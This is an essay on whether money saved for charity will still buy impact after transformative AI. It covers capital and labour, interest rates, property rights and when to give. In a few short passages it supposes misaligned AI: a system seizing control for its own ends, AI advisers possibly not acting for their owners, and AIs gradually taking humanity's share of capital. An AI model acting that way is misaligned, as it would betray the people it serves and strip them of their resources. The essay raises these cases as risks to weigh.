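# Will money still buy altruistic impact after transformative AI arrives?

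## What it means to say that money will or will not matter after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their chief executives expect to succeed within a few years. Anyone who holds money for good causes, whether a household or a large foundation, therefore has to decide whether to spend it before AGI arrives or invest it and spend it afterwards. Investing charitable money in order to give more later is called patient philanthropy. After AGI, a patient donor's investments might have multiplied and might buy far more than they could today, but it might also be that nobody needs donations or that nobody honours old property claims. Discussions such as Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* add an option in between, which is to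 give during the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research.

In this debate, labour means human mental or physical effort that produces something of value. Capital goods are things people have built for use in production, such as factories, data centres and software. "Capital" covers both those goods and the money that can pay for them. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Labour-replacing AI, a more specific term, is AI that does most paid human work better or more cheaply than people do, so that most human labour loses its market value.

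Predictions about money's role in such a world fall into three groups. Some people expect capital to become decisive. L Rudolf L (2024) argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that whoever holds significant capital when labour-replacing AI arrives will keep a permanent advantage. An earlier post, Paul Christiano's *Machine Intelligence and Capital*, starts from a simple model in which whoever controls resources now also controls what they later produce. Christiano called the model empirically untenable, but thought that who owns what shortly after human-level AI might matter for a very long time.

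Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* reports that Elon Musk advised podcast listeners not to save for a retirement 10 or 20 years off, because he expects AI to make everything so cheap that savings won't matter. Others expect money to keep roughly its present value. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay calculated that someone with $1 million owns about two billionths of the world's wealth, assuming a total of $500 trillion. The commenter thought that good investments might raise this fraction and confiscation might wipe it out, but that it could plausibly stay about the same.

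Musk and L Rudolf L could both be right, because they have different quantities in mind. Absolute purchasing power is how much a sum of money can buy, whatever others own. Share of wealth is how much a person owns compared with everyone else, and it determines who wins a contest for something scarce. If a donor's wealth grows by a factor *g* while the world's grows by a factor *G*, the donor's absolute purchasing power is multiplied by *g* at constant prices, and their share of wealth is multiplied by *g*/*G*.

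Suppose a donor's fund grows 100-fold while world wealth grows 1,000-fold. If the donor buys malaria nets and the price of a net stays the same, the fund can protect 100 times as many children, however much richer other people become. If the donor wants to influence a law that others are paying to oppose, or to decide what happens to a distant star system that other people also want, the fund has a tenth of its former influence because its share of world wealth has shrunk.

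Absolute purchasing power can do a great deal even if nobody's share of wealth changes. L Rudolf L calculated that if American billionaires' fortunes doubled 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, giving 1% of their wealth to foreigners could provide every person on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. This would take four years in an economy that doubled every three months. But donors in a world that rich may have no malaria left to fight.

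### The case that capital becomes decisive

L Rudolf L, the pen name of Rudolf Laine, first argues that money itself should survive. Prices carry information between parties who trade, so they should persist as long as there are many such parties. Resources, however abundant, will still be finite, and somebody has to allocate them. He allows one exception, a single AI system that does all economic planning. Some commenters expected exactly this, since the first superintelligence would take control of everything and have no use for trade. He replied that this was plausible but that he did not expect it.

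L Rudolf L's next premise is that capital goods are easy to buy today, but talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin, two years before SpaceX began. Blue Origin had almost as many employees as SpaceX when the essay appeared (11,000 against 13,000), but it is still far behind. He attributes this to hiring. He argues that rich people who lack talent cannot judge it in others, that talent is scarce, and that the most gifted people often care more about a mission than about pay.

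One reader objected that SpaceX had never had less money than Blue Origin, counting its investors, development contracts and income. The objection looks damaging to the example, which does not appear in the revised version of the essay that Laine published with a co-author in 2025. But the premise has other support, since venture capitalists routinely pay high prices to back a few founders against much richer incumbents, which would be odd if money could simply buy the same ability elsewhere.

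Labour-replacing AI would remove the difficulty of hiring talent. A firm that wants a star researcher today has to find one and win them over. A star AI researcher could be copied, so anyone who could pay for the computer chips could have one. Competition among copies would drive down the price, and the AI would have no artistic vision or prior loyalty to overcome. L Rudolf L concludes that money will buy results far better than it does now. A charity short of epidemiologists would gain a lot from this, but its opponents could rent the same AIs at the same price. Everyone's money would therefore buy more, while a donor's share of total purchasing power would stay the same.

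A commenter raised a different objection to the premise, arguing that once AI makes results easy to buy, value will move to whatever production runs short of next, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals. "Capital" will then be a useless category, the commenter argued, because the people who own the bottlenecks will prosper and other owners will not. L Rudolf L answered that chip factories and power stations are capital. The commenter replied that ice cream trucks are capital too, but owning one will not make anyone powerful. I think the commenter has the stronger argument as far as donors are concerned.

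A foundation that keeps its endowment in cash and one that owns part of a power company both hold capital today, but they may fare very differently after AGI.

On this argument, people who have only their work to offer would lose their leverage over governments. A strike in an important sector or discontent in the army forces a government to listen because it needs those workers and soldiers, and it would stop needing them once AI can run the economy and the military. L Rudolf L also expects the routes by which outsiders rise to close. Venture funds could pay AI systems to run hundreds of start-ups instead of looking for founders, and AI would outdo human scientists. Politics might stay open longest, since most voters will probably want human politicians.

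Two replies cast doubt on how soon or how completely this would happen. One reader said that cheap AI labour at first helps the weaker side. A rich litigant can overwhelm a poor one with paperwork because lawyers are expensive, but a competent user of an AI model can now answer it. L Rudolf L agreed that this was an important benefit. Another reader said that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had more money, data and chips than its younger rivals, yet at the time it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was not short of talent either. If rich firms with talented staff still lose to upstarts, a shortage of talent cannot fully explain why rich firms lose, and copying talent may not make incumbents safe.

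The last premise is that nobody will equalise wealth. L Rudolf L relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice. He expects governments to pay some form of universal basic income, but only to their own citizens, and without touching large fortunes while countries compete for investors. The historical record supports the premise less well for AGI than for peaceful politics, because people in this debate take seriously the possibility of a war over the technology, and wars have reduced inequality before. One commenter also expected existing governments to keep control of most resources at first, in which case private capital would count for less than the essay implies.

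If the premises hold, existing advantages become permanent. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, restates the mechanism in terms of investment returns. Everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, so every fortune grows at the same rate and the ranking never changes. Shares of wealth can still shift, however, because, as a commenter observed, people differ in how much they spend, and those willing to wait will slowly gain on those who are not. This favours patient philanthropists, provided property rights last long enough for the difference to add up.

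### States that no longer need their people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) centres on the claim about governments and compares a state with AGI to one that lives on oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly, and to leave more of their people poor, than countries with varied economies. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens are educated, healthy and free to start businesses, while one that lives on oil needs only to get the oil to port. AI would give every government and large firm an income like oil revenue. Drago and Laine think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because AI also replaces soldiers and officials and does not run out.

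They suggest watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a rich democracy's revenue sources began to resemble an oil state's, that would show the curse was taking effect.

The series' own evidence from oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Norway, which was a strong democracy before it had oil, did better than either. So how a state treats its people depends a good deal on politics as well as on the incentive. Drago and Laine accept this, but they doubt that autocrats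 with AI surveillance and drones would need to buy off their subjects as Oman's ruler did.

For donors, the theory implies that money might become better at buying some "results in the real world", such as a vaccine, and worse at buying others, such as a change in what a state does. Much of philanthropy's political influence today comes from paying for research, campaigns and organisers who move voters or officials, and governments respond because they depend on those people. If that dependence goes, the same campaign moves policy less, however cheaply AI can run it. Drago and Laine write that power might come to rest on land, capital, resources and control over AI. A donor who owned some of these would have much more to bargain with than one who could only fund persuasion.

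Need could rise at the same time, since in their default scenario ordinary people can at best hope for charity from the powerful. But all their remedies are meant to happen early. They want to make the world more resilient to AI catastrophes, put AI into the hands of ordinary people and strengthen democratic institutions while citizens still have leverage.

### Why stronger capital is not yet a reason to save

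Even if capital gains power after AGI, a donor still has to compare what a dollar will do then with what it can do now, and L Rudolf L's premises concern only the later dollar. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, made this point in reply to L Rudolf L's essay. According to the summary in *Thoughts on the Eve of AGI* (2025), he argued that hoarding wealth makes no sense if AGI brings either a command economy or enormous growth in wealth. When he says that money won't matter, he means that saving it to spend after AGI is a bad strategy, and he allows that the later economy may well use money.

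His reasons go beyond the risk of losing everything. Small sums will easily satisfy personal wants. Money will still be useful for altruistic aims, but a donor will be competing with nearly everyone else's savings, on the order of a hundred trillion dollars. A donor trying to influence how AGI turns out today is competing with billions. For example, someone who cares about the rights of future beings can lobby AI companies now and face very little opposition.

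The commenter who put $1 million at two billionths of world wealth thought that Kokotajlo had overstated the competition. Less than 3% of income today goes to broadly altruistic ends, and very little of that to the long-term future. Most owners will want things close to home and may trade away distant resources cheaply. An altruist's influence on the matters they care about could therefore be more than ten times their share of wealth. The commenter then set saving against giving:

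- Count the value of a future in which humanity survives as 1. Saving $1 million is worth roughly one part in 100 million of it.
- Suppose donors will spend $10 billion on AI safety before the outcome is settled, and that a further $10 billion would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Then $1 million cuts it by one part in a million.

On these numbers, giving now is about 100 times better than saving. But that result depends on the one percentage point, which is a guess. If the extra $10 billion would cut the risk by less than a hundredth of a point, saving is better. The commenter thought that reasonable people could choose such inputs, and was not convinced that the right amount to save was zero.

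In a separate exchange about holding shares in companies that might build AGI, another commenter doubted that owning more shares would often matter. The commenter argued that it makes no difference if everyone dies, or if all humans receive equal consideration regardless of the stock they own, and that an outcome where shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings is unlikely by comparison. That judgement is hard to check, and it is close to the opposite of L Rudolf L's default outcome. The commenter also argued that only money spent before AGI can raise the chance that things go well, a point that does not depend on how likely shareholders are to gain.

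L Rudolf L told Kokotajlo that the practical conclusion seemed reasonable and probably correct, though not obvious, and that he had never meant to defend saving. He ends the essay by saying he would be sad if a reader took a job in quantitative finance because of it. In a later review, he wrote that people kept misunderstanding the essay. They had discussed whether to save for AGI, while he had meant to write about power that no longer needs people and a society in which ambition and progress stop. He urged readers not to spend what may be the most consequential period in history piling up personal capital. He made a partial exception for philanthropic foundations, which he thought might weigh the prospect that money will soon buy more results against the greater leverage of acting early.

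The remaining case for saving depends on what the money is for. Several commenters distinguished wants that a modest fortune can satisfy from goals that can use almost unlimited resources. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption about personal consumption, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing. In one commenter's example, someone who spends $1,000 a day has about 7 units of wellbeing, the owner of a galaxy has 69, and doubling either budget adds 0.69. Many people think returns diminish faster than that, so that going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year helps a person more than going from $1 billion to $2 billion. New products, like the smartphone, which no sum of money could buy in 1990, could slow that decline.

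Someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible across many star systems faces no such decline, because twice the resources support about twice the lives. A commenter on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* applied this reasoning to buying fractions of galaxies, but admitted that capital might be worth nothing by then. If other people would readily support an altruist's goal, such as ending disease, whoever holds the wealth after AGI may pay for it anyway, and the altruist's savings would then add little. The case for saving is strongest when the goal needs vast resources and the people likely to own them do not share it.

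## Whether wealth survives advanced AI, and what it earns

A donor who saves money to give after AGI needs the investments to grow and needs to still own them by then. A government could confiscate the fund even after it had multiplied a hundredfold, or the fund could stay safe but earn too little to justify the wait.

### Why capital might earn more

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy redistribution interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor, and they earn higher returns because they can hire better managers and get into investments closed to small savers. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

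They argue that his account of history is wrong because capital has always needed people. In their example, a third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands. As savers accumulate capital, each unit earns less, while workers become more valuable and wages rise. This is why the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners instead of workers, has stayed between about 20% and 40% in rich countries. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports their view that capital has not been an easy replacement for labour, at least in the United States.

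Full automation would remove this constraint, because a new machine would no longer need a worker. In Trammell's simplest model, a robot can build *A* robots a year and a fraction δ of all robots wears out each year, so capital devoted entirely to reproducing itself grows at *A* − δ. If *A* = 1 and δ = 30%, about the rate at which graphics chips lose value each year, capital would earn 70% a year. The return would not fall as robots multiplied, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

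Incomes would then be as unequal as wealth, or more so. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and share ownership probably over 0.9. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which contribute nothing to making chips, robots or energy.

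Differences in saving would then compound, with nothing to correct them. Trammell and Patel expect most capital to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, bind themselves and their heirs not to spend it, and take roughly the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth. They expect charitable trusts and foundations to gain too, especially those that commit to spending slowly. US law requires foundations to pay out 5% a year, which would barely slow the growth of an endowment earning 70%.

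Small donors might do worse than large ones. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, and ordinary savers mostly can't buy their shares. If the fastest-growing AI firms stay private, the wealth of a household with an index fund will grow more slowly than a large foundation's, even if both save everything.

The argument depends on automation being nearly complete. If some important products still need people, spending will shift towards those people as everything else gets cheaper, and labour's share of income could rise. Land and raw materials could also eventually limit returns. They earn about 5% of world income now, and Trammell and Patel expect their share to stay low for a long time but to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the available space.

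### Whether human work could stay scarce and valued

Trammell examined the first of these possibilities in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some goods are human by definition. Even a robot that plays the violin perfectly cannot satisfy a listener who wants to hear a person. The number of machines can grow far more than the number of people, so human work might become the scarce good that everyone spends their money on.

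He illustrates this with a person whose wellbeing is

*u* = 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human work. Machines can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing and people at most 1, so this person cares little for the human touch. Now hold *L* at 1 and let *K* grow. Prices in a competitive market follow the value of the last unit consumed. When *K* is 1, human work takes about 9% of spending. When *K* is 5 it takes just over half, and when *K* is 10 it takes 99%, because yet another machine-made good is worth almost nothing.

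Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would get their fill of horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on songs, but people later invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% as rivals brought out alternatives, and advanced AI could invent alternatives to human performers much faster. Enjoying human company also takes time, so someone with far better entertainment at home may skip a concert even if it is free.

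Human work would also compete with other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches, and with contests such as wars and lawsuits, where success depends on outspending the other side. He also lists philanthropy. In principle, a single donor who values every additional happy life equally could drive capital's share to 100% by accumulating enough wealth.

Most of this is argument by analogy, and Trammell grants that people may always pay to watch other people play football. His best evidence is a US study, which found that richer people spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share of income fell as the country grew richer. Wages could still rise in absolute terms, but if their share of income shrinks, people who start with nothing will find it harder to earn fortunes that rival existing ones.

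### What interest rates show about growth

Economists relate growth to the return on savings with the formula

*r* = ρ + θ*g*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ measures how much people discount the future just because it comes later, including the chance of not living to see it. θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer; with logarithmic utility it equals 1. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest.

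At 31% a year, a fund grows almost 15-fold in a decade. But the economy grows almost 14-fold in the same decade, so if population is constant, the fund's share of it rises by only 8%. With growth of 2% and interest of 3%, the share would have risen by 10%. On these assumptions, explosive growth greatly increases a saver's purchasing power but raises their share of wealth no more than ordinary growth would.

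Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (later retitled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*), used the formula to examine what investors expect from AI. Fast growth raises *g*. Expected extinction raises ρ, since there is no point in saving for a year nobody will live to see. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five percentage points to the rate, but savers would gain nothing on average, because the extra return would only offset the chance that nobody survives to collect it. In either case, investors who expected transformative AI soon should demand high interest rates today.

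To check that rates track growth, the paper uses government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which show real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The paper also combines ordinary bond yields with professional forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries, and finds that rates rose when forecasters expected more growth. None of this data includes growth near 30%, so the paper has to extrapolate a long way.

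In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen a lot since then. The US 30-year real rate rose from a low of −0.44% in November 2021 (Multpl, *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, 2026) to about 2.95% on 24 September 2026 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The 10-year real rate was 2.92% on 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). In the formula above, a rate of 3% corresponds to ordinary growth of 2%.

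Much of the increase in yields may have little to do with expected growth. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice their total for 2025. Investors see this borrowing, on top of government deficits, as a leading cause of the increase, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames deficits because long-term yields held steady when AI shares fell in early November. One week of trading is weak evidence, but even by ING's estimate, AI accounts for only a small part of the rise.

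Bond rates also respond little to a small probability of explosive growth. If investors were certain of 20 years of 2% growth followed by 10 years of 30% growth, the 30-year rate would be about 12%. If they gave that future a 10% chance and otherwise expected 2% growth throughout, the rate would be only 3.3%. At a 50% chance, it would be about 5%. The rate stays low because a bond's price averages over possible futures, and the slow-growth ones account for nearly all of its value. Today's rates therefore suggest that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they are compatible with investors giving it a 10% chance.

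Some economists doubt that AI would raise interest rates. Decker (2025, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*) argued that if future goods are much better, a dollar will buy more wellbeing later than now, so people will save more and rates may fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel the effect of growth on rates, but not the effect of extinction risk.

Caleb Maresca reached a similar result in a different way. In his model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe bonds grows from 6% to over 20%. In models of this kind, the gains from AI go to people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to be worse off, so they keep buying them. If Maresca is right, a donor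 could grow rich by holding shares but would earn almost nothing on safe bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found some support for this side. They tracked US government bond yields around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. Investors seem to take AI progress seriously, but the evidence doesn't show whether they expect slower growth, less chance of catastrophe or a larger share for the rich. The findings make a low interest rate weaker evidence that AGI is far away.

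### Why a jump in rates can shrink a fund

A rise in interest rates hurts people who already own long-term assets, because buyers pay less for a future payment when they can earn more elsewhere. The right to an inflation-adjusted $100 in 30 years is worth $41 today at a rate of 3%, $31 at 4% and three cents at 31%. The holder still receives the $100 but misses the growth that others enjoy in the meantime.

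Faster growth raises dividends as well as *r*, so share prices could rise or fall. Leaving risk aside, if dividends grow as fast as the economy, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by *r* − *g*. Substituting the formula for *r* turns the divisor into ρ + (θ − 1)*g*. When θ is 1, growth doesn't affect the price. When θ is 2 and ρ is 1%, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% cuts the price from about 33 times the dividend to about 3 times, a fall of 90%. When θ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. Shares in a company whose profits outgrow the economy could do much better.

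A donor who holds shares through such a fall would collect the larger dividends later, but one who planned to sell just before AGI to pay for urgent work could find that the shares had lost most of their value.

### Whether owners keep what they have

Extinction would make money worthless, and an AI that seized control for its own ends would leave people with nothing to spend, even if it kept the factories running. Money saved until then would do no good in either case, and it would be too late to spend it on preventing the disaster.

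Replying to L Rudolf L, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten raised a happier way property could lose its meaning, in which well-aligned superintelligences govern like benevolent gods and even out human fortunes. He was not optimistic about this, because AI companies and governments each want the systems to obey them. If it did happen, money would again be worthless, but a donor who had saved would lose little, since the AI would presumably already be dealing with disease and poverty.

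Nationalisation, by contrast, moves wealth to the state, and what donors lose depends on how the state uses it. AGI might strengthen the economic case for nationalisation. Trammell and Patel observe that if larger pools of capital earn higher returns, it is most efficient to put all capital in one place, and AIs acting as entrepreneurs could still compete on the state's behalf. A government taking over private endowments would then no longer need to fear losing the founders and managers who make them grow.

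Heavy taxation could do much the same more slowly. L Rudolf L doubts that anyone will equalize fortunes, but Alexander thought it "pretty likely" that voters would tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats once growth no longer depended on them. He noted that taxes high enough to push the return on wealth below the growth rate would eventually make everyone equal. With the formula's 31% return and 30% growth, a yearly wealth tax of 1% would stop a fund from gaining on the economy.

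Collecting such a tax would be hard, because capital can move. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal holdings in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set aside how governments would raise the money and ranked the ways to share it by how much control of capital they give to citizens:

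- **Philanthropic giving** gives them none. The owners simply choose to make transfers to everyone else.
- **Universal basic income** pays everyone cash. Citizens influence firms only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
- **Sovereign wealth funds** make the state a shareholder, which can vote on company decisions and collect dividends even from firms that move abroad.
- **Universal basic capital** gives people their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them.
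- **Universal basic capital with kill switches** would also let citizens shut down some of the machines they own, much as workers can now strike.

A basic income could leave a foundation's endowment in place and tax its returns, while the schemes lower on the list would transfer more of the world's capital to other owners. In every case money keeps its value and moves to people many donors would want to help anyway, but not to the foreign poor. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, since their main underused resource is labour, and a national basic income would not help people in other countries. Donors who care about global poverty may therefore have more reason to hold on to their money than those who care about poverty at home.

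Owners could also lose their wealth without anyone taking it. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay argued that rapid change will create new kinds of capital faster than index funds can include them, and AIs will know better than people which kinds are valuable, so humanity's share will gradually fall towards zero. Laws too complicated for people to follow, or forged records that make ownership impossible to prove, could have the same effect. The money would keep its value but would belong to AIs or to whoever controlled the best ones. Trammell and Patel assume that anyone with a given budget can buy equally good AI advice. The disagreement is largely about whether an owner's AI adviser would act in the owner's interest.

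Alexander argued that property could survive if several AI companies, or many smaller institutions, hold each other in check, because nobody could then assemble a majority of the powerful to overthrow the existing order, just as nobody can today. Trammell and Ho describe how such an order enforces itself. When one rich citizen cheats on taxes, the others still pay for the courts that punish the cheat, because they would be punished too if they refused. Rich countries also support many elderly and disabled people whose labour the market does not value, so economic usefulness cannot be the only thing that holds a legal system together.

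Trammell and Ho add that some shock could upset this kind of arrangement. It also protects the law more than it protects fortunes, since a government strong enough to enforce property rights can also tax fortunes away. And it may not protect ordinary people. Trammell and Patel suggest that citizens whose work has lost its value could keep some power, because many of them could still cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. The same reader replied that viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have good reason to control a population that could make viruses.

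How much these risks should deter a saver depends on what the money is for. A 50% chance of losing everything halves a fund's expected value, but a fund growing 31% a year makes up for that in under three years. That growth is enough for a donor who wants to buy as many malaria nets as possible, if malaria still exists by then. A donor who needs a large share of world wealth gains only about 0.8% a year relative to the rest of the economy, and would need about 90 years to make up for the same risk.

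## Whether to give before or during the intelligence explosion

A donor can compare giving a dollar today with investing it for later by multiplying three quantities. *R* is the factor by which the investment grows, *s* is the chance that the money survives and still serves its purpose, and *m* is the good a later dollar does relative to a dollar today. Waiting is better if

*R* × *s* × *m* > 1.

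If a fund has a 50% chance of surviving and would grow tenfold if it did, waiting does more good in expectation than giving now as long as a later dollar does more than a fifth as much good as a dollar given now (*m* > 0.2).

The test applies to the next dollar, so the answer can change as a donor gives. Someone who has already funded the best projects available today achieves less with the next grant, which raises *m* and strengthens the case for saving the rest.

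Multiplying averages can overstate the value of saving, because investments may grow most in the futures where money does the least good. Suppose a fund is equally likely to grow 19-fold or not at all, with *m* at 0.05 if it grows and 0.35 if it doesn't. The averages are *R* = 10 and *m* = 0.2, so with *s* = 0.5 the test comes out at exactly 1. But the product is 0.475 if the fund grows and 0.175 if it doesn't, so on average a saved dollar does only about a third as much good as one given now.

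### The original case for patience

Trammell made the best-known case for patient philanthropy around 2020. Most people want good things sooner, but a philanthropist has no reason to care less about someone who will need help in 2100 than about someone who needs it today. In the formula *r* = ρ + θ*g*, a fund grows at *r* each year, while the good an extra dollar does falls by θ*g* each year if recipients' incomes grow with the economy. The difference is ρ, so a patient donor profits from other people's impatience. If ρ is 1%, none of it due to extinction risk, and the fund is safe, *R* × *m* reaches about 2.7 after a century.

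Supporters of waiting add that later donors will know more about which charities work. They also think it would be a coincidence if the present offered better opportunities than any future year.

Transformative AI strengthens this argument less than the prospect of high returns suggests. Even if the economy grows 30% a year and the donor's investments return 31%, the donor gains only about 1% a year relative to the economy. To gain more, the donor has to own assets that outgrow the economy by a wider margin, or fund something whose value doesn't fall as people get richer.

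The claim that the present is nothing special becomes much weaker if AI could settle the long-run future within a few years. That counts against funds meant to last for centuries, but not against waiting two or three years, since the most important period might be the intelligence explosion itself. Donors could also learn faster about what works if AIs do much of the research.

### The case for a short wait

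The philosopher William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress could accelerate, both work at the research organisation Forethought. On its podcast in July 2026, they discussed a shorter wait before giving. Presenting early-stage research, they argued that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion and stop treating AGI as a deadline for spending it. They put *R* at 10 to 100 because they think markets have not yet priced in transformative AI.

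They also give reasons to think *m* could be high. Like L Rudolf L, they expect AI workers to remove the difficulty of hiring. Mental work would become cheap compared with everything else, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find what Forethought calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". Patents, for example, reward expensive research with a temporary monopoly, which makes little sense once research is cheap. A foundation might then pay AIs to develop a drug and let anyone manufacture it.

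MacAskill and Davidson would direct AI researchers towards biodefence, information security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). They would also fund neglected subjects that need only thought, such as population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. Another concern is that only a small elite might get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice.

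MacAskill and Davidson themselves have doubts about both *s* and *m*. A donor's values may drift while the money is invested. They suggest handing it irrevocably to independent foundations bound by a constitution, but then the donor can't change course if the constitution turns out to be a mistake. New money could crowd out the donor's, fast spending could attract grifters, and a richer world might offer fewer good uses for donations.

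MacAskill's deeper worry is that people may learn to give well on a large scale only by trying one thing after another in the real world. If a foundation needs five rounds of grants to learn what works, and each round takes a year to show results, it can't fit them into a one-year intelligence explosion, however many AIs it uses.

They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $10,000 can put all of it into one of the best projects available today, while someone with $10 billion would run out of such projects.

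### Saving to buy AI labour

The most developed plan for spending during the explosion is to buy AI labour for safety research. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), described it in an October 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Over 80% of the foundation's grant money went on salaries, but she said that once AIs do the work better than most of its grantees, the money should mostly pay for access to AI models or renting the chips that run them.

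AI companies already plan to use AI to make AI safe, but Cotra guesses that competition will leave them little AI labour to spare for it. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might put the equivalent of 100 on safety. If she is right, an outside funder who paid for the equivalent of another 1,000 would multiply that company's safety effort by 11.

The funder would have to find someone willing to sell. A company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models to itself. Cotra expects the early part of the explosion to be fairly commercial, with the leading companies about a month apart. She is unsure about later, because a small lead can widen when growth accelerates. Chips could also become very expensive. The funder could protect itself by holding shares in chip makers, or by owning chips and renting them out until it needs them, but it would still have to persuade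 an AI company to let the latest models run on its chips.

More AI labour cannot speed up everything. Diplomats from the United States and China would still have to meet and agree, and factories would still have to make protective equipment. In theoretical research, a hundred AIs working in parallel may still have to reach three or four insights one after another, because each builds on the last.

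Foundations may be slow to act. Cotra described grant proposals passing through two to four layers of staff, a process that wasn't designed for committing a billion dollars to a single line of work. Managers might also hesitate for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. She suggests testing regularly whether AI can do grantees' work and spending a larger share on AI as it improves. She would also like society to stretch a one-year explosion to ten years or more, which would give funders time to correct mistakes.

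Cotra does not think donors should hold all their money until the intelligence explosion. Buildings and equipment for biodefence take years to prepare, and the public needs years to become familiar with an idea such as a treaty to slow AI. A member of the safety organisation Apollo Research goes further in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, arguing that funders should already encourage projects able to spend $100 million or more on AI labour. The post suggests that total spending on AI safety should reach $1–50 billion a year within two to three years. If AI labour is already useful enough for grants of that size, donors can get part of the benefit of waiting by funding it now.

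### What happens when everyone's money arrives at once

In August 2026, Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, replied to MacAskill and Davidson's conversation with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. MacAskill had estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the donor should give 30–50%.

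Its main reason is crowding, meaning that an extra dollar achieves less when other donors fund the same work at the same time. Many future donors hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, so their wealth will grow along with that of a donor who waits. In Manifund's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of a $1 trillion total.

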